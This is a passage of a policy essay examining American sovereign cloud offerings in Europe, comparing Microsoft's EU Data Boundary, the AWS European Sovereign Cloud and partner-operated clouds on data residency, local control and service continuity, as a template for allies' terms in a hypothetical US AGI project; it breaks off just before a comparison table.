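# Sovereign cloud offerings by American providers as a template for allied minimum terms in an American AGI project

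## What is being compared: American sovereign clouds and an American AGI project

A sovereign cloud is a cloud computing service sold with added guarantees about where data is stored, who operates the service and which states can interfere with it. The main American sellers in Europe are very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and, on a smaller scale, Oracle. Many of their customers are governments that are allied with the United States but worry about what the US government could make these companies do.

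The same worry would come up on a larger scale if the United States set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and invited allies to join. The guarantees European ministries already ask of a cloud company may or may not be the ones they would need inside such a project.

### Why the dependence became political

A government that uses a cloud rents its computing instead of owning it. A tax authority, for example, keeps its records and runs its software on the provider's machines, and relies on the provider for log-ins, security fixes and backups. The authority does not have to build and staff its own data centres, but the provider can copy its files, unless encryption prevents it, and can shut the whole office down remotely.

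In Europe that provider is usually American. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 70% of the regional market, which was worth €61 billion in 2024. European providers more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29% to 15% by 2022 and has stayed there. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the two largest European providers, have 2% each. The figures in the European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (June 2026) are so close to Synergy's that they probably come from the same data, and I would not count them as a second measurement.

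Europeans are alarmed by American access to their data as well as by American providers' market share. *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces this suspicion to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency intercepted Europeans' communications (Burwell and Propp, 2026). The EU's highest court then struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, the first in 2015 and the second in 2020. In 2018, the CLOUD Act confirmed that American investigators can order providers to hand over data they host abroad.

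These concerns were all about confidentiality. In 2025 the second Trump administration attacked the EU's digital rules, threatened tariffs over them, and briefly cut Ukraine off from American intelligence. Europeans began to fear a "kill switch" as well, an order from Washington that would make American providers stop serving Europe. Burwell and Propp allow that the possibility may be small, but later events have sustained the concern. Berro and Ersen report in *Europes cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant* that an executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm, cited the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services and restrictions on some AI model exports. Her company sells its own sovereign cloud and benefits from the concern, but the concern has some basis. In June 2026 a US export-control directive took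 two frontier AI models offline worldwide.

European governments do not agree on the remedy. Some experts want to decouple from American companies. According to Burwell and Propp, most member states have pointed to the lack of local alternatives and hesitated to discriminate against those companies. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, concluded in 2024 that it was too late for the EU to build systematic challengers to the big American clouds. That leaves room for a compromise in which American providers sell cloud services with added promises.

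### Three forms and three guarantees

American providers' sovereign cloud offerings come in three forms. A **data boundary** is a provider's commitment to store and process customer data within a region, on its ordinary cloud and under its ordinary ownership. Microsoft has completed one covering the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Microsoft 2025). A **provider-owned sovereign cloud** is a separate cloud run by local subsidiaries that the American company still owns. One example is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, whose opening AWS announced in January 2026 (AWS 2026). A **partner-operated cloud** is American cloud software that a locally owned or controlled company runs under licence, such as S3NS in France, a venture between Google Cloud and the French group Thales.

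Buyers of these products are paying for some mix of the following guarantees:

- **Data residency**: the provider stores and processes the data in a given territory.
- **Local control**: local people and legal entities decide who may access, change or stop the service.
- **Continuity of service**: the service keeps running even if the provider or its government wants it stopped.

A data boundary by itself offers only data residency. AWS says customers of its European cloud can keep their data there, including the metadata they create. It also says that only EU residents operate the cloud and that its design allows it to run indefinitely without communication with the rest of the world.

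Data residency, local control and continuity are separate guarantees, though they are easily confused. A server in Frankfurt with German staff and an owner in Seattle shows the differences. The residency guarantee holds because the data is in Germany, and it would still hold if the owner flew in an American crew to run the building. Local control holds only in the sense that the German staff decide each day who enters the server room and who gets an administrator's password, but the owner appoints their managers and can replace them. Continuity depends on whether the server could keep working if the owner sent no more software fixes, spare parts or licences, which neither the server's location nor the staff's nationality settles.

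Now suppose that the parent company in Seattle sells the operating company to a firm in Munich but continues to license the software to it. Control moves to Germany, but the data stays where it is and the new owner still needs software fixes from Seattle.

### Orders to disclose and orders to stop

These guarantees matter most when a state tries to override them. Legal compulsion is a binding order from a state to a company. The Commission's draft law treats two forms of it as separate risks: foreign laws that mandate access to data, and unilateral decisions abroad that disrupt the service.

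A disclosure order requires the company to produce data, but it can produce readable data only if somebody at the company has access to it in that form. The natural defence is to make sure that nobody does. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the company has only scrambled text to hand over. AWS relies on this defence when it writes, in the *Frequently Asked Questions* for its European cloud, that it can respond to legal requests for data only where it has the technical ability to do so.

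An order to stop requires a company to cease supplying a service. Almost any company can do that, so inability is rarely a defence. Even perfect encryption does not keep the service running for the customer. Someone outside the reach of the order could help by continuing to run the machines and software already in place. AWS has also made a provision of this kind. In exceptional cases, authorised employees who live in the EU can get independent access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain the service.

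Neither measure can replace the other. The replica does not protect data from disclosure, because the people who would use it work for an American-owned group, and whether they could read customers' data depends on the encryption. Customer-held keys do not keep a server running. A company structure can therefore protect well against one kind of order and badly against the other, and calling a cloud "sovereign" does not specify which kind the seller means.

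A provider can comply with a disclosure order without interrupting service, and the customer may never learn of it. Customers notice a stoppage at once, and it damages the provider's business with other customers who hear about it. This is some reason to expect fewer orders to stop service, but a single one could do far more harm to a hospital or a ministry than the disclosure of a few files.

Guarding against a stop order is harder when the service is an AI model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are stored in files that a person can copy. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can, without the developer's help, run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. A customer who sends questions to the developer's servers has only access, which the developer can withdraw in moments.

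Running a model on an ally's soil protects the ally less than one might expect. A developer could run its model in a Frankfurt data centre, so that German questions and answers never left Germany, and still deny everyone there access to the weights. Giving the ally a copy of the weights would protect it much better, but a copy is very hard to take back. The weights are therefore the strongest assurance an ally could ask for, and presumably the one the US government would be most reluctant to give.

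### What an American AGI project would be

The AGI project discussed here is hypothetical, a US-led effort, public or public-private, to build AGI. It might be a federal laboratory or the leading American companies working together under federal direction. An ally would most likely join as a junior partner, a state that contributes to the project and comes to depend on its results but cannot overrule the United States. Its contribution could still be substantial. It could provide money, researchers, or land and electricity for data centres, and the Netherlands has ASML, a leading maker of semiconductor manufacturing machines.

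Minimum terms are the conditions without which an allied government would refuse to join an American AGI project or depend on it. If a government asks for a seat on the governing board, fails to get it and joins anyway, the seat was not a minimum term. Minimum terms are hard to observe from outside because governments have reason to overstate them while they bargain. A government that sees no alternative to the American project may have very few.

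As of early October 2026 there is no publicly known project of this kind, only a voluntary accord and a coordinating body. On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the companies' models, and appears to have no legal force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

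The Super Intelligence Force seems to be much less than its name suggests. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the phrase now covers ordinary AI policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a task force that will not function as a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal role, although El Cronista found no timeline in Trump's post. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the Force's stated task, which is to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The announcement lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among those the Force will deal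 with, but not allied governments.

None of this coverage mentions a joint programme to build AGI or a foreign member of one. This doesn't prove that none exists, because governments could keep early talks secret, but an ally that wanted to join today would find no published terms.

### Why start from cloud terms

Cloud terms are a candidate template because American firms have already offered them, in writing, to allied states that distrust American jurisdiction. The parties have had to decide what "in Europe" means and who counts as a local operator, and no one has publicly done the same for an AGI project. There is some evidence that governments want these clouds. When AWS opened its European cloud, it published welcoming statements from officials in more than a dozen countries. AWS chose those statements, and not all of them are unreserved. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal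 cybersecurity office, said that her office would closely monitor how AWS implements the sovereignty features.

Others think the guarantees are mostly for show. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, argues that American sovereign clouds leave Europe's structural dependence in place and amount to "digital sovereignty washing". If this is right, nobody should copy the terms as they stand. They would still be worth studying, because if a promise about data storage gives way to an order from the American government, a promise about a far more valuable AI model probably will too.

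A more basic doubt is that a partner in an AGI project would want more than a cloud customer does. Besides having its data kept safe and its service kept running, a partner would want a say in what the project builds, when it releases the result and who shares in the gains. No cloud guarantee covers any of that. The closest equivalent is the advisory board of AWS's European cloud. Two of its five members are independent of Amazon, but the board deals with the sovereignty of that cloud, not what Amazon develops.

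Customers can also switch to another provider, though slowly. Berro and Ersen report that procurement reviews and worries about migration often stretch public-sector projects to between 12 and 24 months. But a government that left the only successful AGI project might find nothing comparable elsewhere.

The two cases also differ in who makes the promise. A cloud company promises to protect its customers from orders that its own government might give. In an AGI project run or directed by Washington, the government would both give the orders and make the promise, and it could not plausibly promise to fight itself in court on an ally's behalf.

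How much these doubts matter depends on what the ally would do in the project. A government that only hosted data centres and bought access to the finished model would effectively be a customer, and the three cloud guarantees would cover much of what it needed. The Netherlands could reasonably insist on more, because ASML gives it bargaining power.

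## Data residency: keeping data in Europe

A provider holds several kinds of data about each customer and does not make the same residency promise for all of them. This complicates checking data residency, which would otherwise seem the easiest of the three guarantees to check because a server is either in Europe or not.

### Six kinds of data

If a museum keeps photographs on AWS's storage service, the photographs are customer content. In a similar example, AWS's *Design approach* classifies the name of the storage folder, the labels on the images and the list of people who may see them as customer-created metadata. Metadata can be as revealing as content. A folder named "Closure of the Leipzig branch" reveals the closure even if nobody can open the folder.

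The provider also collects data that the customer never set out to supply. Its logs record who signed in, what failed and how long each task took. Its help desk keeps support records such as tickets, error reports and screenshots. Its account and billing data include names, email addresses and usage totals. Someone also has to hold the encryption keys, the secret numbers that make scrambled data readable again.

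### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

Microsoft built its data boundary in three phases, according to its change log. From 1 January 2023 the boundary covered customer content. On 2 January 2024 Microsoft added the personal data in its logs, which it pseudonymises by replacing names and other identifiers with codes. On 26 February 2025 it added support records. Before that, it kept those records in the United States, according to an earlier version of Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*.

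Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, which form part of the customer's contract, commit the company to storing and processing content and personal data in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. For support records, they commit it only to storage there. Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* excludes technical settings and resource names from its definition of content, so much of what AWS counts as customer-created metadata is protected only if it is personal data.

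Some customers have to act to get even this. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's general computing cloud, must choose a European region, and must change another setting to bring their support records inside the boundary. Office customers who signed up in the territory are inside it automatically, unless they bought an add-on that spreads their data over several regions. Microsoft excludes previews and free trials.

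Microsoft's EU Data Boundary has many exceptions. Microsoft staff anywhere in the world may connect to systems inside the boundary to run, repair or secure them. Microsoft acknowledges that European privacy law treats this remote access as a transfer, even though the data stays in the European data centre. Engineers outside Europe can read customer content this way, but they have no standing access to it and must work from locked-down computers. For many services, customers can also switch on Customer Lockbox, which makes engineers wait for the customer's approval.

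Security operations are another exception. Microsoft pools security logs from around the world, mainly in the United States, to catch attacks that logs from a single region would not show. If an account signs in from Madrid and ten minutes later from Manila, only a system with both records can detect the problem. The pool contains pseudonymised logs, some support data and, in rare cases, customer content.

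Microsoft may store some support data outside Europe, including the titles of support tickets, voicemails that customers leave for support staff, and descriptions of faults if the help desk passes the case to product engineers. It keeps records from its consulting projects in American data centres. Microsoft may also copy usernames and email addresses abroad, send some data out to count users and check licences, and route network traffic outside Europe when that is faster or more reliable.

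Other transfers start with the customer. An official may email someone in Washington, open a file while travelling in Japan, or connect a European service to one outside the boundary. Some optional features also send data out of the boundary. In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building applications on AI models, a customer can let the model search with Bing. Microsoft warns in its terms that customer data then leaves the boundary and that its usual data protection addendum does not apply.

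Most of these exceptions have a sensible operational reason, and Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing them. On its current product page, Microsoft claims only that it "limits" the processing of personal data outside the EU, which is fair. The change log shows that Microsoft removed one exception after another during 2023 and 2024 as it moved services such as Teams calls and SharePoint into Europe. Most of the exceptions it has added since the start of 2024 concern AI.

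### How the other promises compare

AWS makes a stricter commitment for its European Sovereign Cloud than Microsoft, which permits remote access under conditions. In an addendum to its customer agreement, AWS (2025) promises not to move or copy content or customer-created metadata out of the EU, except on the customer's instructions or to comply with a valid and binding government order. It also says that its staff outside the EU have no technical means of accessing either kind of data.

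The AWS promise also has gaps. AWS may move operational data, such as performance measurements, out of the EU so that its global teams can plan capacity and look for security problems. The exception for customer instructions may also be wider than it sounds. AWS treats the settings a customer chooses in its control panel as instructions, so a customer that switched on a feature that copies data abroad probably couldn't claim that AWS had broken its promise. Like Microsoft's promise, the AWS one doesn't cover the company's consulting arm.

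| Kind of data | Microsoft EU Data Boundary | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | In the EU and EFTA, with the exceptions above | In the EU, unless the customer instructs otherwise or a binding order requires it |
| Customer-created metadata | No general promise for settings and resource names; personal data has protection | Same promise as for content |
| Logs | Personal data pseudonymised and kept inside, with some copies abroad | Operational data may leave |
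| Support records | Storage inside; ticket titles, escalated cases and voicemails may leave | Staff in the EU provide support; no separate clause on where tickets lie |
| Account and billing data | Usernames, email addresses and licence data may leave | Separate billing and identity systems in the EU |
| Encryption keys | Depends on the key service the customer chooses | Depends on the key service the customer chooses |

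Google and Oracle sell close equivalents. Google's Data Boundary, like Microsoft's, is an option on its ordinary cloud. It lets customers restrict where Google stores and processes content and keep their encryption keys outside Google's systems. Oracle's EU Sovereign Cloud, which opened in 2023 with data centres in Germany and Spain, is closer to the AWS model because Oracle separates it from its other regions. A buyer comparing either with Microsoft should ask for an equally detailed list of exceptions, since a short list may only mean that the provider has disclosed less.

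### What encryption can and cannot hide

Providers often respond to concerns about data location by pointing to encryption. If only the customer can read the data, its location matters much less. How well encryption addresses the concern depends on what the cloud is doing with the data at the time.

A cloud provider can encrypt a file stored on a disk so that a thief who steals the disk can't read it. Engineers call this encryption at rest. Encryption in transit protects the file from anyone who taps the cable between the ministry's laptop and the data centre. Neither protects data in use, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a file into working memory before it can search it, scan it for viruses or feed it to an AI model.

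A cloud that only stores backups never needs to read them, so a ministry can encrypt them before uploading and keep the key to itself. A hosted AI model, however, does in practice need the decrypted text to summarise a document, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still much too slow for everyday use with large language models.

Who holds the keys matters too, and customers usually have some choice:

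- The provider can hold them, which is the simplest arrangement. It then decrypts data whenever the service needs to.
- The customer can manage keys inside the provider's key service, decide which programs may use them and disable them at will. The keys still sit on the provider's hardware, although AWS says that its own operators have no technical means of getting at customer data in its key service.
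- The customer can keep the keys on systems that it controls. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* singles out this external key store as one of the more practical parts of the AWS offering.

With an external store, the cloud typically locks each file with its own data key and then locks that data key with a master key that never leaves the customer's premises. To open the file, the cloud sends the locked data key to the customer's system to be unlocked. The customer gets a record of every request and can refuse any of them. The customer also takes on a new risk, because the cloud service stops working whenever the customer's key system does.

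External keys give little protection once the customer's system approves a request to decrypt a file. The file is then readable in the memory of the provider's machine, just as it would be if the provider held the key, and protecting it there takes special hardware.

AWS runs the virtual machines it rents out on hardware and software called the Nitro System. On an ordinary server, an administrator can usually log in and inspect what is running. AWS designed Nitro without any mechanism for its staff to do so, and has written that claim into its service terms. NCC Group, a British security firm, reviewed the design for AWS and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The review is good evidence about the design, but customers still rely on AWS to build and update the machines to match it. The claim also covers only the virtual machines, so a company that runs a hosted model on one may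 be able to read the prompts through its own software.

Confidential computing goes further by encrypting the memory with a key the processor generates itself, so even the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. Before the customer sends anything, the chip produces a signed statement of which software it is running. The customer's system can check this and withhold the key to its data if the software is wrong. Some chips that run large AI models now offer this. The data is still readable inside the chip, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several of these systems. Confidential computing makes snooping much harder for a cloud operator, but I would not rely on it to stop a determined state that controls the building.

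### Where AI models run

A hosted model needs readable text, so where inference happens matters more than where the provider stores the file. The chips that run large models are expensive and sometimes scarce, which gives providers a reason to send work wherever they have spare capacity.

Microsoft now does this with Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Microsoft's contract terms list Copilot as a service inside the EU Data Boundary. But under what Microsoft calls flex routing, inference for European customers may take place in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, which reproduces a notice from Microsoft, gives the starting date as 17 April 2026.

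Flex routing is on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026. For older customers the default varies, and schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* suggests that it may be off for large businesses and public bodies. Administrators can turn it off, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) confirms that all Copilot inference then stays inside the boundary, even at peak times. If they leave it on, Microsoft promises to encrypt the data in transit and at rest wherever the model runs, but makes no such promise for data in use. The customer should therefore assume that the prompt is readable in the memory of a machine in Virginia, for example, while the model processes it.

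Microsoft also offers Claude models in Copilot. Their developer, the American company Anthropic, processes the data in the United States, although Microsoft still stores it in Europe. Early in 2026, Microsoft kept the models off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom, and did not offer them in sovereign clouds. But a second notice, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, describes a separate setting that Microsoft turned on by default for some customers. If they left it on, Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint could send data to Anthropic outside the boundary from 4 May 2026.

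As of July 2026, customers building their own applications on Claude in Foundry also had no European option. InfoQ (2026) found that Microsoft offered global processing or a fixed data zone, but had no such zone in Europe. It also found that automatic safeguards could flag content for review by Anthropic's safety team, even if the customer had chosen the version hosted on Azure.

### A ministry's document, step by step

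An official in a European foreign ministry might ask Copilot to summarise a confidential negotiating paper. The paper is kept in encrypted form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, in a European data centre. Microsoft's software decrypts it, copies the relevant passages into a prompt and sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to a machine that runs the model.

That machine decrypts the prompt and converts it into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. This doesn't keep the prompt secret, because anyone with the conversion table can turn the tokens back into text. The model then produces the summary, which goes back to the official.

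By now the text has been readable in at least three places: the official's laptop, the server that assembled the prompt and the machine that ran the model. The ministry is responsible for the laptop. Microsoft's promise to process data within the boundary covers the server, but it covers the machine that ran the model only if the ministry has switched off flex routing and the Anthropic models. Even then, the exceptions for remote access and security operations apply.

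Several copies may outlast the request:

- Microsoft may keep the prompt and the summary in the official's Copilot history. Its promise to store content in Europe covers these, even when the inference happened elsewhere.
- The machine that ran the model may keep a cache, a store of intermediate calculations that saves it from processing the same document again for a follow-up question. The promise on processing should cover a cache in Europe. If the prompt went to Canada, the answer depends on whether a short-lived copy in memory counts as data at rest, and the ministry should get that in writing.
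- Many AI services keep prompts that their filters flag as possible abuse, and sometimes let people read them. A paper about sanctions or weapons could easily trigger such a filter. With Claude in Foundry the flagged text may go to Anthropic, beyond the reach of any European residency promise.
- The logs record that the official used Copilot, and when. Microsoft pseudonymises the personal data in them but may send some of it abroad.

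The official can also create a copy by accident. Suppose the summary leaves out an annex and she reports the fault under the title "Copilot ignores fallback position on fisheries". Microsoft may store that title outside Europe. If the case reaches the product engineers, the passage she pasted into the description may leave Europe too. No setting for AI inference prevents this, so the ministry would have to train its staff to keep sensitive details out of support tickets.

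The ministry could avoid much of the problem by running an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, on a machine rented in AWS's European cloud. No model developer would then receive the prompts, and the ministry would decide which caches and logs to keep. The readable text would be in the machine's memory, which AWS says its own staff cannot inspect. The ministry would have to accept a weaker model, because the leading American developers generally do not publish the weights of their best models.

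### What residency secures

When the settings are right, residency benefits a government because the data sits in a building that European regulators can inspect, and European courts can enforce orders against the people who run it. AWS promises to keep data in the EU, but Microsoft's boundary also includes Switzerland, where EU law does not apply directly, so a ministry that needs its data under EU law should also specify the country.

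An auditor can check where machines are and where data flows, but nobody can check a promise about how a company would behave in a crisis. These audits are not wholly independent, though. Under the addendum, AWS selects and pays the auditors who check its security, and it treats their report as confidential. AWS also wrote the framework that auditors use to assess its sovereignty claims.

Residency alone still leaves open whether an American order could reach the data or stop the service.

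For an ally in an AGI project, the important residency clause would be the one about inference. Storing an ally's files in its own country costs little, so an American project could probably agree to it without much argument, but running the model there ties up scarce chips. If the project were short of computing power most of the time, as seems likely, an exception allowing inference elsewhere during peak demand could apply on most days.

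## Local control: who owns and runs the service

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud belongs to a German company whose managers and engineers live in the EU, but Amazon owns that company. Whether this amounts to local control depends on which risks concern the customer, because an owner, a manager and an engineer with administrator access can each do different things to a cloud.

### Six components of control

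A provider can hand some parts of control to Europeans and keep the rest:

- Ownership: who holds the shares, and so who can sell the company, close it or change its rules.
- Management duties: whose interests the managers must serve and whose instructions they must follow.
- Staffing: who employs the people with administrator access, and where those people live.
- Physical infrastructure: who owns the buildings, machines and network connections.
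- Software and updates: who writes the code, and who decides whether a new version goes onto the machines.
- The power to say no: whether anyone local can refuse an instruction from the provider and make the refusal stick.

The power to say no depends heavily on the other five. An engineer on the night shift in Brandenburg can refuse to run a command, but if her employer can give the job to a colleague, her refusal only delays it.

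Microsoft's EU Data Boundary runs on Microsoft's ordinary cloud, so it leaves all six where they were. The AWS cloud changes more.

### How Amazon set up its European cloud

Amazon (2026) opened the cloud on 15 January with one cluster of data centres in Brandenburg and more than 90 services, well under half of the roughly 240 Amazon counted across AWS in mid-2025. The company plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German site and to add smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal.

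Four new companies run the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, each a GmbH, or German private limited company. AWS names the parent as AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH. One subsidiary owns and operates the infrastructure, and another employs the people who run the services. The third holds the trust certificates, digital credentials that let a customer's computer confirm it has reached the real service. If staff in Seattle controlled the certificates, they could revoke them, and customers' software might reject the service even while every machine in Brandenburg was still running.

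Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough* compares the German parent to an independent company that buys from AWS. The German parent manages its own finances and keeps its revenue, although its results end up in Amazon's accounts. Techzine also notes that it is not a direct subsidiary of the American parent. The extra layer makes little practical difference, since Amazon is still the ultimate owner.

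Amazon lets two independent local companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate its AWS regions in China, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction*. Chinese law keeps foreign companies from running such services themselves. Germany has no such rule, and Amazon kept full ownership of its operating company there.

The German parent has two managing directors, both EU citizens who live in the EU. Stéphane Israël, the former head of the rocket company Arianespace, runs operations, and Stefan Hoechbauer oversees governance and compliance. Israël also leads AWS's digital sovereignty work worldwide, and Hoechbauer is also AWS's vice president for sales in Germany and central Europe. Each has a legal duty to act in the German company's interests, but in a GmbH with a single owner, German law largely lets the owner decide what those interests are,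 provided that creditors are safe.

The managers have an advisory board of five, all EU citizens and residents. AWS lists three of them as Amazon employees, who work on public policy, software monitoring and legal affairs. The two independent members are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general and former NATO commander, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive. In June 2025 Amazon had planned a board of four with only one independent member, so it moved some way towards its critics. The Amazon employees can still outvote the independent members, but the board may have little to vote on, since AWS describes its task as receiving briefings and giving the managers advisory opinions.

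The rules on staff are stricter. AWS warrants in its contract that the only people who may operate the services or control the systems are EU residents or citizens who work for an EU-registered AWS company and are in the EU while they do the job. An American who lives in Berlin can therefore qualify. AWS has said it is gradually moving to EU citizens only, to make sure operators have lasting ties to the EU, but the December 2025 contract does not promise this change.

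There is some evidence that the separation works. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News post by an AWS engineer in the United States who wrote that he could see nothing inside the European cloud, even in the service his own team develops. He has to talk a European colleague through any repair there, so one that would normally take a day or two can take a month. A single forum post is weak evidence, but AWS would have little reason to invent a complaint about delays.

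As the engineer's story also shows, AWS's global teams still develop the software, and the European staff may consult them when something breaks. People elsewhere therefore hold much of the knowledge of how the cloud works, even though European staff run it.

Customers sign their contract with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, AWS's ordinary European contracting company in Luxembourg, and not with any of the four German companies. If Amazon dismantled the German structure, a ministry could sue the Luxembourg company for breaking its promises, but the ministry would have no vote or other right in the German companies.

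### What German law lets the owner do

The shareholders of a GmbH normally choose its managers. IHK's *The status of the managing director*, a guide from a German chamber of commerce, explains that the articles of association, the company's founding rules, can give that right to another body. Here Amazon has plainly chosen the managers. Its advertisement for the post, *Managing Director*, appeared under the German branch of the Luxembourg company. Amazon announced Kathrin Renz as the first managing director in June 2025. By the launch seven months later the two managers were Israël and Hoechbauer, though nothing suggests that a quarrel led to the change.

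Once managers are in post, the owner can tell them what to do. Under the GmbH Act's *§ 37 Restrictions on power of representation*, managers must keep to the limits set by the articles and, unless the articles provide otherwise, by shareholders' resolutions. German lawyers read this as giving shareholders a general right to instruct managers, even on individual business decisions. Amazon could tell the managers which supplier to use or when to install an update. The board of a German stock corporation, by contrast, runs the company on its own responsibility, and shareholders cannot give it such instructions. A provider that wanted to give its European managers real independence could start by choosing that form.

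An instruction does not bind a manager if following it would break the law or drive the company into insolvency. Under the section, restrictions on managers also have no legal effect on outsiders. If Amazon forbade the managers to renew a contract with a European network operator and they signed it anyway, the contract would normally hold. A manager who defied Amazon could therefore still commit the company to contracts before being dismissed.

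*§ 38 Revocation of appointment* allows the company to remove a manager at any time, leaving him only any compensation his contract provides. The articles of association can restrict removal to cases with important grounds, such as a serious breach of duty. AWS says that its articles give the managers and the advisory board additional rights, and a customer should check whether they include such a restriction.

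Even a well-drafted restriction may not hold against a sole owner. *II ZR 71/23* (2024), a ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, arose from a dispute at the football club Hannover 96. The club was the only shareholder of a GmbH whose articles let a four-member supervisory board, rather than the shareholder, appoint and dismiss the managers. The club picked only two of the board's members. It had also promised a commercial partner, in a separate contract, not to change the articles without the partner's written consent. In July 2022 the club dismissed the manager anyway, with immediate effect.

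Two lower courts held that the dismissal was void, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that it was valid. A shareholders' resolution that ignores the division of powers in the articles can be challenged, but as a rule only by a shareholder, and the club was the only shareholder. The club's broken promise to its partner was a matter between the two of them and did not invalidate the dismissal.

The parallel with Amazon is close. If its articles said that only the advisory board could remove Israël, Amazon could probably remove him anyway, and neither Israël nor a customer could have the decision set aside. Bieniek and Laudahn, in *Limited liability company law*, warn against applying the ruling too broadly. The outcome of another case would depend on which power the owner had overridden and how lasting the breach was, and the owner might still have to pay damages. Unlike the dismissal of one manager,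 abolishing the advisory board would change the company permanently and would presumably need a formal amendment to the articles.

AWS's contract requires it to give customers 12 months' notice before a material change to the articles, unless the advisory board unanimously agrees that the change harms neither the cloud's independence nor AWS's obligations to customers. Either Lavigne or McSweeney, acting alone, could therefore force AWS to give notice, which is a more useful power than giving opinions, although neither could stop the change. The contract also lets AWS skip the notice if the change is "necessary to comply with applicable law", without specifying whose law.

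### Could local managers refuse?

Defenders of the AWS structure usually argue that the staff in Germany would refuse an unlawful instruction. Their terms of employment require them to follow EU law, and AWS trains them to handle government requests under that law. AWS also says that EU staff must help review any law-enforcement request for restricted data. One Hacker News user cited by InfoQ suggested that Amazon could tell the US government that its European employees had refused because complying would break EU law.

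Suppose that Amazon, under an American order, told Israël to copy a ministry's personnel files to Virginia. If the transfer breached the EU's data protection regulation, the instruction would not bind him, and by obeying it he would expose the company to heavy fines. Amazon could dismiss him, but his successor and the engineer who had to run the command would face the same law. Amazon would need a chain of people willing to break the law of the country they live in. This weakens the objection that an owner can simply replace its managers, at least when the order is to disclose data. Whether an American court would accept the refusal as an excuse depends on how such courts treat subsidiaries.

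The defence is much weaker against an order to stop the service. Winding down a business is usually lawful. Customers might have claims for breach of contract, but a manager who refused to close the cloud only because of those claims would be defying an instruction that probably binds him. German or European authorities might step in to keep a critical service running, but that protection would come from the state rather than from the managers.

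Local staff can also refuse only what they recognise. Sceptics quoted by InfoQ suggest that Amazon could disguise a command or temporarily send American employees to Europe. Sending a team would break the contract unless its members became employees of a European AWS company and either lived in the EU or held EU citizenship. A disguised command is harder to rule out, because the engineers in Brandenburg might unknowingly install a new function that AWS had hidden in a routine update. There is no evidence that AWS has done this or wants to. The outside review of the Nitro System, which runs AWS's rented machines, addresses part of this concern, but according to InfoQ it is unclear whether anyone has checked the rest of the software for back doors.

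Amazon could also damage the service by withholding updates. It would need no cooperation from anyone in Germany to do this, and Israël's refusal to cooperate would not supply the missing security fixes.

### Giving the operation to a European company

Partner-operated clouds deal with the owner's power over managers by changing the owner. Three of them matter most:

- S3NS is a French company that Thales, a defence and electronics group, controls. Google supplies the cloud software and holds a minority stake.
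- Bleu belongs to two French companies, the telecoms operator Orange and the IT services group Capgemini. Microsoft supplies its Azure cloud and its office software but owns no shares.
- Delos Cloud is a wholly owned subsidiary of SAP, the German software company. It offers the same Microsoft products to German public authorities.

Google cannot dismiss the head of S3NS, and Microsoft cannot dismiss the managers of Bleu or Delos. The local operators run the software in data centres separate from the American companies' ordinary clouds. They also hold the administrator accounts, so a Microsoft engineer in Redmond cannot log in. When the local staff cannot fix a fault, they have to describe it to the American supplier or let its engineers advise under supervision, which presumably causes the same sort of delay the AWS engineer complained about.

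New software still comes from the United States. The supplier builds and signs each update, then delivers it to the operator, which holds it in an isolated area. The operator verifies the signature, scans the code for known security problems and runs the update on test machines to see whether it does anything unexpected, such as contacting an unfamiliar server. If the update passes, the operator's own engineers install it.

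This kind of inspection is good at catching crude tricks. It is much less likely to catch a small, deliberate weakness among the millions of lines of code in a modern cloud, particularly one that looks like an honest mistake. Many updates also repair security holes that attackers already know about, so every day an update spends in quarantine leaves the service exposed. An operator will probably hurry urgent updates through, so a hostile supplier could avoid careful inspection by labelling its update urgent.

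The table below compares the structures. The entries on the power to say no are judgements.

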